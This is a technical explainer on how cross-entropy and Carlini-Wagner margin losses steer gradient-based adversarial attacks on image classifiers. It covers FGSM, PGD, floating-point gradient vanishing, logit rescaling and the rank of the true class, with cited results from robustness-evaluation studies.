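# How cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses steer adversarial attacks, and how far they push down the true class

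## What a loss function does in an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced one for every sample they tried on the image-recognition networks they studied. Most methods for making adversarial examples use gradients. The attacker chooses a numerical score, called the loss, calculates how it changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Several different losses will produce a wrong label, but they can affect the rest of the classifier's output very differently. The correct label may drop one place in the classifier's ranking or fall to the bottom.

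A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and the true class $y$ is the image's correct label. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so ranking classes by logit or by probability gives the same result. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking, so both depend only on the differences between logits.

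### The attack problem and the usual ways of solving it

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible without exceeding a set size:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(z(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\epsilon$ is the budget. A common budget is 16/255, or 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Every pixel in the altered image must also stay within that scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem, in which training adjusts the network to keep the worst-case loss small.

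Croce and Hein (2020) call $L$ a surrogate in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label is either wrong or not, so the gradient of this objective is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* that the rank of the true class can't be differentiated either, because it is a whole number. The attacker therefore increases a smooth surrogate, hoping that this also changes the label or the rank.

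The simplest way to climb is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(z(x), y)\right)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels near $x$, with slope $g_i$ at pixel $i$, changing each pixel by $\delta_i$ would add $g_i \delta_i$ to the loss, independently of the other pixels. When each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the loss would increase most if every pixel moved by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The total increase would be $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which can be large in an image with many pixels even when $\epsilon$ is tiny.

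Real networks are not linear, and one big step often misses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, put the error rate under FGSM at about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same three researchers had already proposed the obvious remedy in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016): take many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

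$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(z(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

Clipping moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within that range, so an attacker can retry from a different point if an attempt fails. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly. For a given loss, then, the starting point made little difference to the final value, but changing the loss function changes the surface that the attack climbs.

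An attack may also keep increasing the loss well after the label has flipped. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD needed a median of three iterations to fool an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. Three widely used software libraries do not check for success along the way and run every iteration the user requests. In a run of 20 iterations, most of the steps may therefore come after the attack has succeeded. Those later steps don't change the success rate, but they do affect where the true class ends up.

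### How the loss reaches the pixels

By the chain rule, the gradient on the input splits into a part that comes from the network and a part that comes from the loss:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla_x z_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}$$

Each vector $\nabla_x z_k$ shows how the logit of class $k$ changes with each pixel. It depends on the network and the current image but not on the loss, which sets only the $K$ weights $w_k$. A positive weight pushes the attack towards raising that class's logit, and a negative weight towards lowering it.

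For any loss that depends only on differences between logits, the weights add up to zero, and the sum can take a more telling form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} w_k \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

An adversarial attack tries to raise a rival class's logit above the true class's, and the loss function determines how much weight each rival gets. Cross-entropy weights the rivals in proportion to their current probabilities, while the Carlini-Wagner margin loss puts all the weight on the rival with the highest logit.

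The weights do not determine how far each logit moves, because the attacker can only change pixels, and a pixel change that raises one logit will generally shift others too, including those with zero weight. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but they defend reasoning about logits by arguing that a good direction there, carried back through the chain rule, should give a nearly as good direction on the input. This is a plausible heuristic rather than a proof, and it needs experimental support.

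FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so their steps depend on the direction of the weight vector, not its length. For example, a loss with weights $(-1, 1, 0)$ and one with weights $(-100, 100, 0)$ produce the same step, because multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies every component of $\nabla_x L$ by 100 and leaves its sign unchanged.

This holds in exact arithmetic, but computers use finite precision. When a classifier is very sure of the true class, the cross-entropy weights are all close to zero. Croce and Hein showed that the computed gradient can then become exactly zero at almost every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves those pixels unchanged. PGD was ineffective against one defended network for this reason, and dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.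 Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace such failures to rounding and to underflow, in which a number too small for the computer's format becomes zero.

### Attack settings

Everything so far describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label $t$ in advance and tries to put it first, typically by stepping so as to lower the cross-entropy for $t$:

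$$x_{t'+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_{t'} - \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(z(x_{t'}), t)\right)\right)$$

where $t'$ counts the steps. Kurakin and colleagues had a reason for wanting this that bears directly on rank. ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, and untargeted attacks on it tended to yield what they called "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog taken for another. They chose as target the class that the network considered least likely, in order to get a dog taken for an airplane instead.

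A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a change to the input using one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the victim. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classifiers this way, reaching misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's with only 800 queries to the victim model. The loss steers the surrogate's logits, and whether the victim's logits change in the same way has to be tested.

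Attacks also differ in whether they cap the change to the input or minimise it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between causing a confident mistake and keeping the change small. A fixed-budget attacker seeks a confident mistake within a set limit on the change. A minimum-norm attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues first posed the problem this way, in a targeted version. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes an earlier method, DDN, that combines the two approaches by maximising a loss within a given budget and then repeatedly shrinking the budget.

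The smallest successful untargeted change moves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where the true class scores nearly as high as the class that overtook it. The true class therefore normally ranks second. Aiming for a lower rank makes sense only when some of the perturbation budget is left after the label flips.

### Pairwise margins and the rank of the true class

For each class $k$ other than the true one, the pairwise margin is

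$$m_k = z_k - z_y$$

It is positive when class $k$ outranks the true class. Leaving ties aside, three facts follow:

- The classifier gets the input wrong exactly when the largest margin is positive.
- The true-class rank is one plus the number of positive margins.
- The true class comes last exactly when the smallest margin is positive.

Yu and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as trying to turn the largest margin from negative to positive, which is all that top-1 success requires. Top-$k$ success is stricter for an untargeted attack, because the true class must leave the first $k$ places, so at least $k$ margins must be positive. For a targeted attack, top-$k$ success gets easier as $k$ grows, because the target class need only reach the first $k$ places. Zhang and colleagues use the term "interest class rank" for the rank of the true class in an untargeted attack or the target class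 in a targeted one. An image's interest class rank determines, for any $k$, whether the attack succeeded.

This example uses a photograph of a husky and a classifier with five classes. The logits below are invented. Outputs A and B come from two attacks on that photograph.

| | Clean image | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (true class) | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Malamute | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Wolf | 2 | 1 | 1 |
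| Teapot | −4 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Airliner | −7 | −7 | −0.5 |
| Largest margin | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest margin | −12 | −10 | 2.5 |
| Probability of husky | 71% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| True-class rank | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Both attacks succeed, with "malamute" as the new label. In output A, only the malamute logit exceeds the husky's, while in output B all four rival logits do. The largest margin over the husky is 5 in both cases, and the husky's probability is below 1% in both. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is 5.0 for A and 5.5 for B. An attacker who saw only these figures would think the two outputs were similar. The husky can have a tiny probability and still rank second, because one rival can take nearly all the probability without changing the order of the other classes.

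The difference matters for a system that shows several labels, such as a photo search that offers its three best guesses. The user still sees "husky" with output A but not with output B. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar gap in a test on 102 images, where FGSM with a budget of 16/255 cut top-1 accuracy to 36.3% but left the true class among the top five for 58.8% of the images.

How far the true class falls can also matter when the altered image has to survive noise, compression or a camera. A disturbance has to reverse two of the margins in output B to bring the husky back into the top three, whereas in output A the husky is still there. B's advantage is less clear when it comes to keeping the husky out of first place. A disturbance that changed each logit independently would have to reverse four margins in B and one in A, but one that only raised the husky's logit by more than 5 would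 undo both attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. With I-FGSM at 16/255, 40.4% of the successful attacks failed at top-1 after the photograph, and 69.4% failed at top-5. The attack aimed at the least likely class was much stronger on the digital images, where it cut top-1 accuracy to 1.0%, compared with 28.4% for I-FGSM, but 72.2% of its successes failed in the photographs. An attack that does more damage to the digital image therefore does not necessarily survive better. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterative methods rely on subtle pixel patterns that photographing destroys. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to finished untargeted attacks and found that the true class climbed back a long way under every loss they compared, although it stayed lowest under the losses that had pushed it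 lowest before.

For many purposes, how far the true class falls in the ranking doesn't matter. If a system acts only on its top label, outputs A and B do the same harm. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, doesn't depend on it either, because an input counts as lost once any margin turns positive. With only two classes, the losses can't differ in this respect, because the true class can fall no lower than second.

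## Cross-entropy as an attack loss

Most image classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, so an attacker who needs a loss to maximise already has one. For an image with true class $y$, it is

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The weight on each logit follows by differentiating. The first term contributes −1 to the true class and nothing to the others. The second contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$, to every class. The weights are therefore

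$$w_y = p_y - 1, \qquad w_k = p_k \quad (k \ne y)$$

or, as a vector, $P - Y$. Here $P$ lists the probabilities, and $Y$ is the one-hot vector of the true class, with a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else.

Pairwise margins make the effect on the rivals easier to see. Dividing the top and bottom of $p_y$ by $e^{z_y}$ gives

$$L_{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{m_k}\Big)$$

and the derivative with respect to $m_k$ is again $p_k$. An attack on cross-entropy thus tries to raise every rival relative to the true class, each in proportion to its current probability. The input gradient splits into a size and a set of shares:

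$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{k \ne y} q_k \nabla_x m_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}}$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ is the total push, and $q_k$ is the share that goes to class $k$. The true class's logit doesn't appear in $q_k$, so the shares depend only on how the other classes' logits compare.

A rival one logit ahead of another gets 2.7 times the other's share, and a rival five logits ahead gets 148 times. With many classes, though, the weak rivals' shares can add up. In a 1,000-class network, 998 rivals each five logits behind the runner-up would together receive 6.7 times the runner-up's share.

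### Three phases of an untargeted attack

The husky photograph from the previous section shows how the push changes as an attack proceeds. The table covers the clean image, output A, and two invented cases, one in which the network is far more confident and one in which husky and malamute tie.

| | Husky logit | Malamute logit | Total push | Malamute's share | Wolf's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
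| Very confident | 20 | 4 | 0.00000013 | 88% | 12% |
| Clean image | 5 | 4 | 0.29 | 88% | 12% |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 88% | 12% |
| Output A | 3 | 8 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero while the network is confident. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) describes this in the early steps of PGD, when a well-trained model gives the true class a probability near 1 on most inputs, so no rival class contributes noticeably to the gradient. In exact arithmetic, though, PGD's step from the very confident case would use the same weights, up to a constant factor, as its step from the tie.

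Near the boundary the total push is about a half, and in this example most of it goes to the runner-up. When a step raises malamute's logit relative to wolf's, malamute's share of the push grows, so the next step puts more weight on malamute. The class that leads early has a large advantage, but it doesn't always win, because a class with a lower logit may respond more strongly to changes in the pixels.

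After the crossing, the new winner soon has nearly all the probability. The weights approach −1 for the true class, +1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. Further steps then mainly widen a single gap, and the loss keeps rising as they do, since it can never be far from the largest margin:

$$\max(0, m_{\max}) \;\le\; L_{CE} \;\le\; \max(0, m_{\max}) + \log K$$

The term $\log K$ is 1.6 for five classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Once malamute leads the true class, husky, by 50 logits, the loss lies between 50 and 51.6, wherever the logits of wolf, teapot and airliner fall below malamute's. An attacker who sees the loss rise from 50 to 60 learns almost nothing about the rank of the true class.

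The husky's rank can still get worse in this phase. The weight of −1 lowers its logit, and classes that receive no push may end up above it. How far the rank falls depends on the network, so it has to be measured.

Pushing an image further after it is first misclassified can make an attack more reliable. Some defended networks add randomness to every prediction, so an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Croce and Hein note that cross-entropy suits such defences because maximising it keeps reducing the confidence in the true class. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, cross-entropy left fewer images correctly classified than their own DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences. The widest gap was 7.19% with cross-entropy against 12.63% with DLR.

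### Targeted attacks lose their gradient after success

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen label $t$, which is the same as raising $\log p_t$. The gradient it follows is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_{k \ne t} p_k \nabla_x (z_t - z_k)$$

and the total push is $1 - p_t$. This reverses the order of events. At the start the network gives the target almost no probability, so the push is close to its maximum of 1, and nearly all of it works on the gap between the target and the true class. As the target takes over, the push fades. It is 0.001 once the target's probability reaches 99.9%.

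The gradient therefore grows stronger during an untargeted attack and weaker during a targeted one. The weakening doesn't affect sign-based steps until the gradient is small enough for rounding to matter, but rounding can then stop the attack from raising the target's logit far above the others. Most remedies are for transfer attacks. For example, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that a high temperature makes targeted cross-entropy behave almost like a loss that only raises the target's logit.

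### When the computed gradient is zero

Carlini and Wagner encountered this problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), when they attacked networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence divides the logits by a temperature $T$ during training but not afterwards, so the finished network's logits are $T$ times larger. FGSM and two other attacks failed because the gradients were almost always zero. The distilled networks were no harder to fool than ordinary ones once the attacker divided the logits by $T$ again, or took gradients from the logits instead of the probabilities.

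In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes in two stages as the true class's lead grows. The largest 32-bit number below 1 differs from 1 by about 0.00000006. If the true class leads its only serious rival by 18 logits, $p_y$ differs from 1 by only about 0.000000015, so it rounds to exactly 1 and the weight $p_y - 1$ becomes zero. The rival's own weight, about 0.000000015, is still nonzero, so the attack pushes the rival's logit up but no longer pushes the true class's logit down. At a lead of about 103 logits, the rival's probability also underflows to zero, and the gradient is then zero.

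A defender can cause zero gradients without making the network more robust, since multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes no decision. Croce and Hein saw PGD fail for this reason on a network that Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had trained for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each divisor, they recorded the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero and the robust accuracy under PGD. Dividing the logits removed zeros from the gradient, and the measured robustness fell towards its real level.

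On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein ran seven versions of the attack on undivided cross-entropy, with different step sizes, with and without momentum, and with an automatic choice of step size. All seven left accuracy at 78.94%. This agreement is a warning sign, because step size should affect the result of an attack that is succeeding in raising its loss. The same attacks on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss left accuracy between 40% and 42.3%, and AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, left it at 40.22%. Almost half of the apparent robustness came from the way the attack computed its gradients.

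*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes the same mechanism and applies the division only to images on which the original attack has failed. It concludes that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the loss was near zero when it failed. Defensive distillation also divides the logits, but during training. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling* reports strong robustness in networks trained at high temperatures and attributes part of it to the strength of the gradient update. An evaluator would want to attack such networks with rescaled logits too.

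Cross-entropy can also fail for reasons other than zero gradients. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared 19 defended networks and found four on which stronger attacks beat PGD with cross-entropy by more than seven percentage points. One of the four had very large logits and the resulting precision problem. Another had logits close to zero that hardly differed from one another, so the loss changed little between iterations. Dividing those logits by 100 would make the differences even smaller.

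### Multiplying the logits instead

A defence called GAIRAT, short for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, shows what can happen when an attacker scales in the other direction. Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked images. GAIRAT also counts how many PGD steps each training image survives, and gives more weight in training to those that flip quickly. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked it with PGD after multiplying the logits by 10. They compared it with standard adversarial training and with a milder variant, "friendly" adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

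| Robust accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | The same, logits × 10 | PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts | The same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Under ordinary 20-step PGD, GAIRAT looks seven points more robust than standard adversarial training. When each network is attacked with the scaling that hurts it most, GAIRAT is almost three points less robust. The unscaled figures come from the defences' own papers, whereas Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT themselves, so the two halves of the table aren't perfectly comparable. But they also tried factors from 0.01 to 100 and found the same pattern, with GAIRAT weakest at 10 and the other two at 1. Running PGD for 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy,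 so extra iterations wouldn't have exposed the weakness.

Hitaj and colleagues explain the result as a restored gradient and cite Croce and Hein's test in support. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them makes underflow more likely. The shares $q_k$ suggest a better explanation. Multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ changes them to

$$q_k = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

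If a network's logits lie close together, cross-entropy spreads the push over all nine rival classes, and little of the perturbation budget goes toward the runner-up. Multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the push on the runner-up. That would explain why GAIRAT loses accuracy under the scaled attack if its logits are close together, but Hitaj and colleagues did not report whether they are. The explanation would also fit the other two networks, where scaling weakened the attack. There, the push may already have been concentrated enough, or scaling may have made the gradients vanish.

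Rescaling the logits can restore a gradient that rounding had destroyed, and it always changes how much weight the attack gives each rival class. No single scaling factor suits every network, and Hitaj and colleagues had to search for the one they used.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried to remove the dependence on logit scale entirely. They first showed that multiplying one adversarially trained network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed its accuracy under PGD. In the network's last layer, the logit of class $k$ is, apart from a constant, the dot product of the features $f$ extracted from the image and the class's weights $W_k$. This equals $\|W_k\| \|f\| \cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Xu and colleagues keep only the cosine, multiply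 it by a fixed number $s$, and compute cross-entropy from the result.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so for moderate $s$ the true class can't get a probability that rounds to 1, and rescaling the network's logits has no effect. The attacker still has to choose the scale $s$. The cosines may also rank the classes differently from the logits because they leave out the lengths of the weight vectors, so the attack increases the loss of a slightly different classifier from the one it has to fool.

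### Floating-point error and its correction

Yu and colleagues looked for the best scale mathematically. Let $z_{(1)}$ be the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ the next, and so on, and let $c$ be the number that multiplies all of them. While the true class is still on top, they write the cross-entropy gradient as a sum over neighbouring places in the ranking:

$$c\,(1 - p_{(1)}) \nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}) + c\,(1 - p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) \nabla_x (z_{(3)} - z_{(2)}) + \dots$$

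The probabilities here come from the scaled logits. Only the first term concerns the gap that the attack must close to change the label, so Yu and colleagues focus on computing it accurately. They divide the largest possible rounding error, $2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, by the size of the term to get a relative error, which is smallest when $c(1 - p_{(1)})$ is largest. The term shrinks when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large because $p_{(1)}$ approaches 1, so the best value lies in between.

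The bound treats the rounding error as a fixed amount, which fits the true class's weight because the computer calculates it by subtracting two numbers close to 1. It fits a rival class's weight less well, because a tiny floating-point number keeps its relative precision until it is near underflow.

An earlier correction by two of the same researchers, called MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the gap between the top two:

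$$L_{MIFPE}(z, y) = L_{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}, \quad T = 1$$

The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division, the top two logits are exactly 1 apart, however confident the network is. The choice $T = 1$ came from experiment. The new version, T-MIFPE, replaces it with a value $t^*$ that the attack recalculates at every iteration. With only two classes, the best value satisfies $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28, close to the experimental choice.

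The rule changes once an untargeted attack has succeeded. Yu and colleagues show that the relevant terms then grow steadily with $t$, and they set it as high as underflow allows:

$$t^* = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda\,(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}{z_{(1)} - z_y}\right)$$

In 32-bit arithmetic $\lambda$ is about 103, where $e^{-\lambda}$ becomes zero. If the true class is second, the formula widens the gap between it and the winner to 103, so almost all the upward push goes to the winner. Plain cross-entropy already tends to do this after the crossing, and the correction strengthens that tendency. There is therefore no reason to expect more accurate gradients in this phase to lower the true class's rank.

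Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 iterations of PGD and tested only untargeted attacks. On the Atzmon network, robust accuracy fell from 79.12% with cross-entropy to 40.15% with MIFPE and 40.12% with T-MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks in the same setting, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points further than cross-entropy did. T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most about 0.2 points, and MIFPE did slightly better on two ImageNet networks.

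The drop of 39 points is good evidence that numerical error can ruin an evaluation. The smaller gains are harder to attribute to numerical error, because dividing the logits by $\Delta$ also changes each rival's share of the push. Running unscaled cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, since it would reduce the rounding error without changing the shares. Even with the correction, the attack misses some adversarial examples. On one CIFAR-10 network, T-MIFPE left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 iterations, left it at 39.76%.

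### Final loss and robust accuracy

Even with accurate gradients, the loss that an attack reaches does not reliably show whether it succeeded. A misclassified image has $p_y$ of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.69. With ten classes, a correctly classified image has $p_y$ of at least one tenth, so its cross-entropy is at most 2.30. An image with a loss between those values could be classified correctly or incorrectly. An average over many images is even less informative, since a few very high losses can offset many low ones.

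Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss at every step of PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained one small network design in three ways: on clean images, on images attacked with a budget of 0.1, and on images attacked with a budget of 0.2, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each cross-entropy attack took 20 steps, and the recordings covered 3,000 images per network, all classified correctly before the attack.

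| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained with budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks ended with mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small difference with their 60-point gap in robust accuracy and concludes that mean loss doesn't reliably separate robust networks from weaker ones. But the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the 60-point gap appears at 0.2. At 0.1 the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising. A fair test would also compare the losses at 0.2.

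Durgule also recorded the step at which each image's predicted label first changed. With an attack budget of 0.1, most images changed label at the first step on the network trained on clean images. On the network trained with a budget of 0.1, the changes were widely scattered across steps, and on the one trained with 0.2, many images kept their label through all 20 steps. In these attacks, the step of first change separated the three networks more clearly than the loss did.

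## The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Cross-entropy has a small gradient with respect to the logits while a network is confident, because its weights on the logits are probabilities. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss uses the logits directly, so its gradient with respect to them stays the same size throughout an attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tried seven losses for a minimum-norm attack and chose this one because it found the closest adversarial examples. The slides for their 2017 talk on *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* present the importance of the loss function as one of two key insights.

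### Seven candidate losses

For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, Carlini and Wagner start from this problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$D$ measures the size of the change, and $C$ is the label that the network predicts. The last condition keeps each of the $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the label, so they replace it with a function $f$ that should be zero or negative exactly when the network predicts $t$. They then add $f$ to the distance:

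$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much distance the attacker will accept in return for a lower $f$. If $c$ is too small, the image stays near the original and keeps its label. If $c$ is too large, the first steps lower $f$ without regard to distance, and the attack ends with a larger change than necessary. With the margin loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded for $c$ above 1, but the changes were larger.

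Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most searches nearly converge within the first 1,000 steps of a round. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls this many iterations impractical for adversarial training, which needs new attacks on every batch of images.

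The comparison of the seven losses used 1,000 MNIST images. The table gives the formulas as Carlini and Wagner published them, with the average distortion in $L_2$ distance (the straight-line distance between two images) and the success rate in brackets. "Softplus" is $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$.

| | Formula | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
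| $f_1$ | $1 + \log p_t$ | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $\max(0, \max_{i \ne t} p_i - p_t)$ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$ | $\max(0, 0.5 - p_t)$ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
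| $f_6$ | $\max(0, \max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t)$ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

These figures come from runs that optimised $w$ and set each pixel to $(\tanh(w)+1)/2$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner also tried two forms of clipping, and $f_6$ came first or within 0.01 of first each time.

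The best loss, $f_6$, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and it became the Carlini-Wagner loss. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss, $f_1$, also always succeeded, but with 25% more distortion for a random target. The gap in distance may be smaller, because these figures are probably squared distances. The same paper gives an average $L_2$ distance of 1.76 for its finished attack on random MNIST targets, and 1.76 squared is 3.1, not far from the 3.47 reported for $f_6$.

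The three losses built from differences of probabilities, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, failed on more than two-fifths of random targets, which seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst performer of the seven. These three losses have reasonable average distortions only because the averages leave out failed attacks. For $f_2$, distortion falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder, since only the easiest images remain in the average. When the attack clipped pixels after each step instead, $f_2$ succeeded on 74% of random targets, but with an average distortion of 15.06, compared with 3.41 for $f_6$.

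### Why cross-entropy needed more distortion

Carlini and Wagner blame the constant $c$. They drew a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along it. The correlation was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A probability calculated from a steadily rising logit follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first and steep near the boundary. They report that the gradient of $f_1$ averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. For the loss to start changing the image, $c$ has to be around a million, which is far too large once the gradient has grown. For $f_4$, which has the same problem, the average $c$ was $10^6$.

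A simplified search along one line shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only two classes, and the true class leads by 14 logits, a lead that shrinks by one logit per unit of distance $d$. The attacker starts at $d = 0$, minimises $d^2 + c f$ in small steps, and needs to reach $d = 14$. The distance term pulls the image back with strength $2d$, and the loss pushes it forward with strength $c$ times the slope of $f$.

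| Loss to minimise | Slope at the start | Slope at the boundary | Smallest $c$ that works | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, $f_6$ | 1 | 1 | 28 | 14 |
| Cross-entropy for the target, $-\log p_t$ | almost 1 | 0.5 | 56 | 14 |
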